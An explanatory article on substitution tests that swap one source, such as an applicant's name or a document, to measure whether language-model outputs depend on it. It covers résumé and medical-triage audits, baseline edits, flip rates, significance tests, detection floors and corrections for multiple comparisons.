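# Substitution tests for whether a model's output depends on a specific source

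## What is a substitution test, and what kinds of dependence can it reveal?

A substitution test determines whether an output depends on a particular source by replacing that source and keeping everything else the same. For example, suppose a company uses an AI model to screen job applications. A researcher submits a résumé under the name Emily Walsh and records whether the model recommends an interview, then submits the same résumé under the name Lakisha Washington. If the recommendation changes, and the difference persists over enough repetitions to rule out chance, the recommendation depended on the name.

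A substitution test swaps or removes one source, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outputs. The source is the person, organization, work or document whose influence is in question. Two inputs that differ only in the element under test form a matched pair, and the flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the model's answer changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the résumé version of the test on fourteen language models, with 24,024 matched pairs per model and a one-word yes-or-no answer to each application.

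The same procedure can show whether a medical recommendation changes with the patient's gender, whether an essay gets a lower mark under a different byline, or whether a chatbot used the document it cites. These questions need an experiment because the output alone rarely shows what influenced it. For example, a job rejection can look the same whether the applicant's name or work history caused it.

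### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024) describe this process in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. A neural network takes in the user's request, or prompt, and the text written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats these steps until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At high temperatures, unlikely tokens come up more often, and near zero, the sampler nearly always draws the most probable token.

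The probabilities depend on the context and the weights. The context is the text that the model receives with the request, including instructions, pasted files and any documents that a search tool has retrieved. The weights are the numbers inside the network, which the developer set beforehand by training it to predict text from a huge collection called the training data. Parametric memory is what a model can reproduce from its weights without having it in the context. For example, a model uses parametric memory when it recites the opening of a famous novel with no copy in its context.

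Language models are also stateless, as Chatzi and colleagues point out: the model itself carries nothing over from one request to the next. (Some chat products do save earlier conversations, but they work by putting the old text back into the context, and a tester has to switch that off.)

### From job applications to but-for causation

John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning behind substitution tests in 1843 as the method of difference: if a phenomenon occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases share every circumstance except one, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. By about 1970, British researchers were using fictitious job applications to study how employers treated minority candidates. American researchers often sent matched pairs of white and minority actors to real interviews instead. Critics objected that no two actors are alike in everything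 but race, and that the actors knew the study's purpose.

Paper applications avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They used Massachusetts birth records to choose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that people did not associate with the expected race. They sent four résumés to most ads, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each kind an African American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African American-sounding names. The gap of 3.20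 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks associated with eight more years of work experience.

The four résumés sent to each employer were different, since sending the same résumé under two names might well have revealed the experiment. Random assignment of the names evened out these differences across the whole sample. The result is therefore an average and does not identify which employers discriminated; 83 percent of the ads produced no callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan also noted that they had varied names, not race itself, and that an employer might overlook a name or read something else into it.

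American discrimination law applies Mill's reasoning to individual cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire or refuse to hire someone "because of" race, sex and certain other traits. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court read those words to require but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the trait. Under this test, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An outcome can have several but-for causes. For example, a collision might not have happened unless one driver ran a red light and another turned without signaling. So if replacing a source changes a model's output, the source is a cause, though perhaps a minor one. An unchanged output doesn't rule out that the source contributed, because another source may have been enough by itself.

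The legal weight of an unchanged output depends on the statute. Since 1991, a plaintiff can also win under Title VII by showing that a trait was a "motivating factor," sometimes even if it was not a but-for cause. Under Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, the plaintiff must show that race was a but-for cause, according to a unanimous 2020 ruling that the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* discusses alongside *Bostock*. An audit that found no change should therefore count for more against a Section 1981 claim than against a Title VII claim.

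### The comparison, and why one run cannot supply it

Written as a formula, the quantity that a substitution test looks for is

Y(source A) − Y(source B), with all else fixed,

where Y is the measured output, for instance 1 for an interview and 0 for none. This is the definition of a causal effect that Holland (1986) gives in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, adapted to sources. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Emily against Lakisha is one question and Emily against a blank space is another, so "does the name matter?" has no answer until the tester says which name goes in its place. Holland also restricts causes to things that could have been otherwise for the same unit, which in that account rules out a person's race. A name at the top of a page qualifies easily.

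We usually cannot observe both values. A pupil who has spent fourth grade on one arithmetic program cannot spend the same year on another. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, but acknowledges that some everyday cases seem to avoid it. We can learn what a light switch does by flicking it because we assume that the lamp behaves the same from minute to minute and that one flick doesn't affect the next. A stateless language model seems likely to meet both assumptions, provided that its owner has not updated it between the two requests.

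But Holland also considers a light that had already been going on and off for no apparent reason. A language model's answers can vary in the same way when they are sampled at random. If a model recommends an interview 60 percent of the time under either name, the name has no effect, yet a single run under each name will give conflicting answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Testers usually address this by running each version many times and subtracting the averages, which estimates how much the name changes the probability of a recommendation. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that testers should then compare this change with the effect of a baseline edit that should not matter, such as a paraphrase.

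Setting the temperature to zero, as Gao and colleagues did, does not remove all the variation. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City." He traced the cause to the server, which handles many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. A one-word answer has far less room to vary than a long biography, and Gao and colleagues had thousands of pairs to average over, so this does little to undermine their audit as a whole,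 though it is a reason to be wary of any single pair.

Chatzi and colleagues take another route and hold the randomness itself fixed. In their version the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the t that maximizes log D(t) + U(t),

where D(t) is the probability of token t and U(t) is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a choice that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. The tester regenerates the same noise, changes one word and runs the model again. Reusing an ordinary random seed will not do when the changed word sits partway through the answer, because the noise then falls out of step with the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to text that already exists, by inferring noise that could have produced it.

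Replay gives a definite answer for a single pair, but that answer depends on an assumption about the sampling mechanism. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce identical probabilities and still imply different answers about what the model would have written. Replay also requires control of the sampler, which outside users of a commercial model generally lack. For them, averaging over repeated runs is the practical choice.

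### Label, content and training data

"The output depends on this source" can mean several things that people confuse. Suppose a user pastes a newspaper investigation into a chatbot and asks whether the company it describes is in trouble. The answer may depend on the source label, which here is the newspaper's name at the top. To test this, the tester replaces the name with another newspaper's and leaves the article unchanged. The answer may also depend on what the article reports, which the tester can check by keeping the name and changing the figures, or by removing the article. Finally, the answer may depend on the newspaper's archive, if the developer trained the model on it years ago. Editing the prompt can't remove the archive from the weights, so a direct test needs two models with the same training, except that one never received the archive.

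| Dependence on | What to swap | What to hold fixed | Who can swap it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source label | The name, byline or web address | The content under the label | Anyone who can write the prompt |
| The content of a document in the context | The document, or the passage that matters | The label, the question and any other documents | Whoever supplies the documents; if a product retrieves them itself, usually its operator |
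| A work in the training data | The training set, with the work and without it | Everything else about the training | The developer, or someone else with the data and computing power to train the models |

The last column helps explain the confusion. Changing a name in a prompt costs almost nothing, while retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, so people are tempted to test the name and draw conclusions about the training.

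Even a finding about labels holds only for the task that produced it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models using Chilean surnames as labels. When the prompt forced a guess about social background, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite-coded surnames than for common ones. When the same model scored otherwise identical applicants, the surname made practically no difference to the scores.

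An artist's name in a prompt can affect a generated image even if the model never trained on that artist's work. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "Artwork from" followed by the name of one of 70 living digital artists. An image classifier then chose the best match for each picture from 73 labels. It chose the artist in the prompt 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent expected from guessing, so the name does change the picture. But when Casper and colleagues repeated the exercise with 70 randomly generated names, the classifier still matched six of them, or 8.6 percent. Barring a coincidence, no artists had those names, so the generator had no work of theirs to train on. The names may have suggested a nationality or gender that showed up in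 the images.

Six matches is a small number, and the gap between 81.0 and 8.6 percent suggests that training on real artists' work matters for the group. But for any one artist, a picture that changes with the name does not establish that training on that artist's work made the difference. Casper and colleagues knew their 70 artists were in the training data because they had picked people with more than 100 images in the dataset, not because of the name swap.

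A test can also lead people to conclude wrongly that a model did not train on an artist's work. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski," a game artist who had objected publicly to AI copying, no longer produced his style. Fortune (2022) listed the loss among the company's responses to its critics, and some users suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied it, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said the company had replaced the component that links the words of a prompt to images, and that the new one had been trained on far fewer artists. If that is right, Rutkowski's pictures were still in the training data after his name stopped producing his style. A test can also miss training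 on an artist's work when the dataset contains few of their images. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) found that imitation scores for such artists stayed at a baseline of about 0.2 and rose only as the number of images grew. An artist with a handful of pictures in the dataset could type in their own name, see nothing familiar, and wrongly conclude that the generator had never trained on their work.

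## How much must the output change before it counts as evidence?

Most substitution tests give less clear results than the comparison between real and invented artists' names. Yang and colleagues took 919 multiple-choice medical questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference and swapped all the gendered words. A small language model changed 14.9 percent of its answers after the swap, and 14.1 percent when they instead reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone. Without the second figure, the first would look like serious bias. If the two edits had the same effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 27 percent of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05. So the test gives no good reason to think that gender mattered more to this model than wording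 did.

A larger model changed 7.4 percent of its answers under the gender swap and 6.0 percent under rewording, with a p-value of 0.04. Gender probably affects that model's answers, but only the excess of 1.4 percentage points over rewording is evidence for this.

A flip rate therefore means little by itself. To interpret one, a tester has to build the pairs carefully, measure how often the model's output changes when the same input is rerun, choose a baseline edit and a measure, run a statistical test, and work out the smallest effect the test could have detected.

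### Building the pairs and repeating the runs

Keeping everything but the source the same is harder than it sounds. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rate job applications from 1 to 5 under various names. When they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43. But their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications, which had also averaged lower under the original instructions (2.96, compared with 3.39 for the others). Once they gave every application the same mix of names, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names. The safest design is to write one template and run it under every name.

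The next step is to submit the same text repeatedly and measure how often the answer changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent ten times on identical text for each of 16 invented patients. Two runs on the same patient disagreed on a given yes-or-no decision 8.7 percent of the time. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither size nor vendor predicted it, so a rate measured for one model or decision can't be assumed to hold for another.

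Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how a real effect adds to this background. Let p be the probability of a yes under source A and q the probability under source B. With one run of each version, the probability of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

Half the term in square brackets is the average rate at which two runs of the model on the same input give different answers. The last term is the square of the source's effect. If changing the source lowers the probability of a yes by 10 percentage points, that effect adds only 0.01 to the flip rate, or one flip per 100 pairs. A flip rate no higher than the background is therefore poor evidence that the source has no effect.

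Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove this background variation, and it also changes what the test measures. In principle, the model then always gives its most probable answer, so a source that moves the probability of a yes from 51 to 49 percent changes the answer, while a larger shift from 90 to 60 percent does not. If a company runs its product at a higher temperature, the audit should use the same temperature.

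### Every edit changes more than one thing

Repeated runs don't settle whether the source caused a change or whether almost any edit would have done the same. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit of a text is a compound treatment, meaning that it makes other changes besides the one the tester wants. To change a patient's gender in a prompt, for example, the tester might replace "male" with "female," switch the pronouns or choose a new first name. Each of these edits also changes how common the words are and how the text breaks into tokens, and the model may react to any of these changes.

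Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they ask how losing ten kilos affects health, since the answer depends on whether diet, surgery or illness caused the loss. The question has a single answer only if every version of the treatment has the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues list three options for testers when this assumption fails. They can define the edit more narrowly ("the effect of replacing this word with that one"), try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or settle for an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues chose a form of the third option and asked whether the targeted edit has a larger average effect than a baseline edit.

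The baseline has to change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5 percent of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, a small model changed 6 percent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60 percent, it changed 14 percent. An edit's effect would therefore look too small if the baseline changed much more text, as when a one-word gender swap is compared with a full rewrite, and too large if the baseline changed much less. To match the sizes, they had another model paraphrase each text repeatedly, up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target.

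They then used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues tested four edits on three yes-or-no questions, with two models and five measures. The edits were swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think," and adding colorful language such as "really" and exclamations. Only five of the 120 tests were significant, all involving colorful language and the smaller model. Because several measures detected the same change, these five results amount to two findings, one on managing at home and one on visiting a clinic. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

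The result for colorful language is a little doubtful, because some of those edits were too long to match with paraphrases. In one case the colorful version took 222 token changes to a text of 58 tokens, and the closest paraphrase took 142. Most of the mismatches were small, though, and Yang and colleagues doubt that they explain the result.

Other baselines gave different verdicts. Compared with adding one irrelevant sentence ("A family member came with me to the appointment"), several of the style edits had significant effects on both models. Compared with simply running the same prompt again, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model were significant, including two gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. (The two analyses used different statistics as well as different baselines, so the baseline may not account for the whole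 difference.)

Which baseline to use is an open question. A paraphrase can shift the emphasis of a medical history or make the patient sound less reliable, and the model may be right to change its answer. Such changes raise the baseline and can hide a real effect. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses random word substitutions as its baseline, and these seem even more likely to damage the meaning. It makes 20 such substitutions in each text and counts a win when the name swap flips the answer and the random edits flip it less often on average. It requires wins in more than 55 percent of texts. But a win requires the name swap to flip the answer, so by this formula a name that consistently changed 15 percent of decisions would fail.

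The most convincing baseline is probably an edit of the same kind that doesn't change the attribute being tested. If the test replaces a woman's name with a man's, the baseline would replace it with another woman's name. If the test replaces a newspaper's name, the baseline would use another newspaper of similar standing, though the tester has to decide what counts as similar. For future work, Yang and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach of defining a range of acceptable small edits and checking whether the targeted edit stands out from them.

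### Four measures and what they miss

The flip rate is the simplest measure. It works with any model and is easy to explain. But it misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, and it doesn't distinguish flips that favor a group from flips that go against it.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. If P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k under the two sources, and M(k) is their average, then

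JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where the sums run over all the possible answers. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if the probability of a yes falls from 95 to 85 percent, the JSD is about 0.02, although the most probable answer is still yes. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD reliably detected effects of moderate size that the flip rate almost always missed. However, a rise from 85 to 95 percent gives the same 0.02, so JSD says nothing about direction. It also requires the model's answer probabilities, which the vendors of some commercial models do not provide, and it makes little sense for long free-form answers.

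A signed regression effect does capture direction. Yang and colleagues use the equation

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where dᵢ is +1 if the edit to text i turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. Δᵢ is the model's score after that edit minus its score after the baseline edit, and εᵢ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. With this coding, the estimate of β is just the average of dᵢΔᵢ, or how far the score moves on average when the person becomes a woman. The regression gives a size and a direction in one number, but opposite effects cancel out. If a model favors women for half the jobs and men for the other half by the same amount, β is zero.

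McNemar's test needs only the yes-or-no answers. It looks at the pairs that flipped and asks whether they flipped one way more often than the other. If b pairs went from yes to no and c went from no to yes, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If the edit has no effect on the probability of a yes, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. With few flips, testers should compute the exact probability instead, treating each flip as a fair coin toss. Four flips are too few for significance, since the p-value is 0.125 even if all four go the same way. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that flipped, so a small p-value doesn't mean that the source changes many decisions. Like the regression, it misses effects that cancel out.

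Testers often divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts to get a standardized effect size, which can also mislead. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and changed one field of each respondent's profile, such as gender or education. With 100 respondents, run-to-run noise alone produced an average standardized effect of about 0.09. If a model shifts every respondent's answer by nearly the same tiny amount, the standardized effect is very large because the shifts hardly vary. It is safer to also report the shift in its original units.

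### The amount of change and its direction

Suppose a tester has a model screen 1,000 job applications under the name Emily. The tester then has the model screen them twice more, once with Emily changed to Lakisha and once with the name Emily kept but each application paraphrased.

| Edit | Yes to no | No to yes | Total flips | McNemar statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily becomes Lakisha | 40 | 20 | 60 | 19²/60, about 6.0 | 0.014 |
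| Paraphrase | 30 | 28 | 58 | 1²/58, about 0.02 | 0.90 |

The direction of the changes suggests that the name matters, even though it flips only slightly more decisions than a paraphrase does (6.0 percent versus 5.8 percent). Twice as many applications lost an interview under Lakisha's name as gained one, and chance would rarely produce that split. The net loss is 20 interviews per 1,000 applications, or two percentage points.

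The total flip rate hardly moved because the name's effect enters the formula as a square. If the name lowered every applicant's chances by two percentage points, it would add 0.02², or 0.0004, to the flip rate, which is less than one extra flip in 1,000 pairs. Most of the other flips occur on applications that the model could have decided either way regardless of the name.

The direction of the paraphrase flips matters too. If they had also split 40 to 20, the imbalance under Lakisha's name might come from editing the application rather than from the name. Edits that preserve meaning could well push answers one way, and *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests for this in models that judge whether a text is biased. It adds noise that leaves the meaning intact, then uses the coin-toss version of the test to compare how often verdicts change from "neutral" to "biased" with how often they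 change the other way.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, a medical audit, Young and Matthews (2026) found much the same pattern as in the invented example. They asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale, using 9,346 pairs that differed in the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0 percent of pairs. It changed 9.9 percent when they swapped the name for another of the same gender and race, and 11.9 percent when they removed name, age and gender from both versions, leaving no relevant difference between them. These rates differ little. But under the gender swap, the model gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. The corresponding ratios were 1.02 for the same-gender name swap and 1.00 with the details removed.

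Nemotron-3-Super had by far the highest flip rate of the five models, at 43.8 percent, but its flips were nearly balanced, with a ratio of 0.92. DeepSeek's ratings disadvantaged one gender much more consistently, so ranking the models by flip rate would wrongly make Nemotron look the most biased.

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5 percent to random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. They checked the background rate by running 500 cases twice through one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and found a rate of 0.4 percent. DeepSeek's flip rate of 11.9 percent with the details removed suggests that its background rate was far higher, so exceeding the threshold is weak evidence for that model.

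Their results also show that averages can hide opposite effects. Overall, Gemini-3-Flash gave women the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as men. The ratio was 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44, which slightly disadvantaged men, and 2.13 among those 65 and older. A tester who looked only at younger patients might have cleared the model, so it makes sense to check the direction of the effect within subgroups, preferably ones chosen in advance.

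Yang and colleagues' method does find bias when they test for direction. They gave two models short biographies of professors and nurses, asked which profession each person had, and swapped the gender. For the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, with a very small p-value. If the model was evenly split on a biography, that would cut the probability of "professor" from 50 to about 38 percent. Few answers flipped because the model was rarely close to evenly split.

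The same distinction limits one of Yang and colleagues' null results. They re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of high-stakes decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, using 70 scenarios and two Llama models. Calling the person Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of a favorable answer by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline. All of these tests measured the size of the change and ignored its direction. If the paraphrases moved answers just as far but in random directions, their average shift would be close to zero, so a test of the signed shifts might have reached a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because each comparison ran in only one direction, from a fixed reference profile, but they could still have run a paired test on the signed shifts.

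When a test compares more than two sources, the amount of change is easy to misjudge. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each profile six names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they found that this gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs and took this as substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is larger on average than the difference between two. For normally distributed noise it is 2.25 times as large, which accounts for nearly all of the ratio they found.

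They therefore compared the gap with the range expected among six scores that differ only by noise. They also shuffled the six group labels at random within each profile, thousands of times, to see how often chance would produce differences between the groups' average scores as large as the real ones. The two methods picked out different cases. In two of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt they tested, the scores were spread unusually wide but no group consistently did worse. In four others, all in hiring, the groups differed consistently although the spread was no wider than noise.

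### Planted effects and the detection floor

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it could have found something. The detection floor is the smallest effect that the test would probably have caught. Testers usually set it at the effect that would be significant in 80 percent of repetitions, which is roughly

detection floor = 2.8 × standard error,

where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one repetition of the whole test to the next. In the invented example, the net loss of interviews has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the floor is about 2.2 points. The observed effect of two points is slightly below it. The tester was a bit lucky, since a test of this size would miss a true two-point effect more than a fifth of the time.

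Testing more cases makes smaller effects detectable, and up to a point so does running each case more times. In simulations of their six-name design, Morla and colleagues needed about 50 profiles with two runs each, or 36 with three, to detect a group effect half as large as the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. The two options require almost the same number of requests per name (100 and 108), and they recommend the second because a third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

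The formula assumes that the test works as intended. Testers can check this by planting a dependence of known size and seeing whether the test recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the rankings from a medical part of their audit. Their estimates were 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50 and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error were so wide that zero was also plausible. The published disparities they wanted to check were 0.09 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, so these results do not show that the test could detect differences that small.

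Planting an effect in the rankings checks only the statistics. It can't show whether the model misread the prompt or ignored a name. Yang and colleagues used a control that runs through the model. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers, so the swap clearly registered. For the opposite control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer. On the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely significant and the other four were not significant. Tests of whether a model used a document it cites need a similar control, with no planted effect.

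To argue that an effect is absent or too small to matter, testers need an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes there is no effect and looks for evidence of one, whereas an equivalence test assumes the effect is at least as large as some margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller. The tester should set this margin in advance. In practice, the tester calculates a 90 percent confidence interval and declares equivalence if the whole interval is within that margin of zero.

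Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for ranking job applicants at the published 0.067 positions. Their first sample had a detection floor of 0.25 positions, so finding no difference meant very little. They then added 12,000 ranked applications, which lowered the floor to 0.074, and the new interval ruled out any disparity larger than 0.052. They did not add data for loans and medical triage, where the floors were 0.13 and 0.23, so the audit could have missed a disparity of the published size there.

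### Related pairs and many comparisons

All of these calculations go wrong if the tester counts related pairs as independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues made ten runs for each of 16 patients, which gives 45 comparisons per patient for each of six decisions, or 4,320 in total. If these were independent, the 8.7 percent rate of self-disagreement would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7.8 to 9.5 percent. But the comparisons share runs and patients, and one difficult patient can account for many disagreements. To see how much the rate depended on which patients they had picked, Bellibatlu and colleagues redrew whole patients at random, with all their runs, and got an interval of 5.6 to 11.7 percent, more than three times as wide.

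The invented hiring test could have the same problem. If its 1,000 pairs came from 50 résumés with 20 pairs of names each, one unusual résumé could account for the whole surplus of 20 flips against Lakisha, and the p-value of 0.014 would be far too low. The tester should treat the résumé as the unit of analysis and use enough different names that no single name can produce the result.

Running many tests creates false positives even when each test is sound. Among 120 tests of sources that have no effect, about six will be significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to MedPerturb in groups of 12 tests, which lowered the threshold to about 0.004. The result for Lakisha would not pass if it were one of 12 tests.

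The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. This is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5 percent. It therefore suits an audit that screens many groups and follows up on the accepted results. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to 36 planned comparisons, and none passed.

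Either way, researchers have to decide which tests to correct together. Morla and colleagues had planned to correct across every combination they tested, but some of those reused the same data, so they kept one result for each combination of model, task and prompt. Four results passed. Six would have passed under the original plan, and three under a stricter correction that allows for any kind of relationship between the tests. The researchers changed their plan after seeing that the data overlapped, and they reported all three counts.

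## Do language models judge people differently when only the name changes?

They sometimes do, but usually not by much. In the largest recent audit of hiring decisions, swapping a white-sounding name for a Black-sounding one changed a model's rate of positive answers by at most about three percentage points. Which group benefits depends on the model and on whether it is screening an applicant, estimating a salary or rating a patient's pain.

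Early audits found bias in opposite directions. In 2024, Haozhe An and colleagues had language models write emails accepting or rejecting job applicants, and the models favored white applicants over Hispanic ones. The same year, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to jobs and found that the models favored female-associated names in only 11.1 percent of cases. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews both results. But according to Vohra and Ravikiran, Gaebler and colleagues had models assess applicants for teaching jobs in 2024 and found that the models favored women and minorities. These audits used different models, applications, names and measures, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the results to diverge.

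### Fourteen models, one hiring question

Gao and colleagues removed some of this confusion by giving fourteen models the same task. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four matched pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their first and last names differed. The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and asked it to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance the applicant to a phone interview.

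The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs it advanced only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 pairs only the one with the Black name. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favored Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more also favored Black names, but their gaps were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models. The other four showed no significant gap.

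| Model | Release | Only the white name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Flip rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 for white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 for Black names (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14 for Black names (not significant) |
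| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 for Black names |

GPT-oss-120b changed its answer twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but its changes went in both directions almost equally often. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer least often of all fourteen models, yet nearly two-thirds of its changes favored the Black name. Gao and colleagues did not rerun identical applications, so we don't know how many of these changes would have happened with the same name.

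Their human benchmark is a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues put the experiment's gap in favor of white names at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, while Keita and colleagues put it at 2.1 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased than human recruiters if the gap is 1.6 points, and about as biased if it is 2.1.

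Percentage points can mislead here, though, because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of applicants. It rejected roughly 10 percent of applicants with Black names and 8 percent of those with white names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where most applications got no reply, a 3.2-point gap meant that white names received 50 percent more callbacks than Black names.

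The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested favored women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. On this view, early models reproduced patterns in their training data, and developers later overcorrected. This is plausible, but the audit didn't test it and included only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo. Age can't be the whole explanation either. Meta released two Llama models four months apart, and the smaller one favored Black names by 3.01 points while the larger had a gap of only 0.16.

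### Does the form of the question matter?

Vohra and Ravikiran set out to test another explanation for the conflicting audits, which is that researchers asked the question in different ways. Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid had found that models favored Black applicants by 0.090 points when rating requests one at a time, but placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower when ranking requests side by side. If the form of the question can reverse a result, it might explain many of the earlier disagreements.

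The study looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each domain had twelve applications, and each application appeared under 40 different names, covering white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four.

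Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants, in three formats and three domains) was significant after correction. Their direct test for a reversal in hiring is weak evidence by itself, because its margin of error included a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

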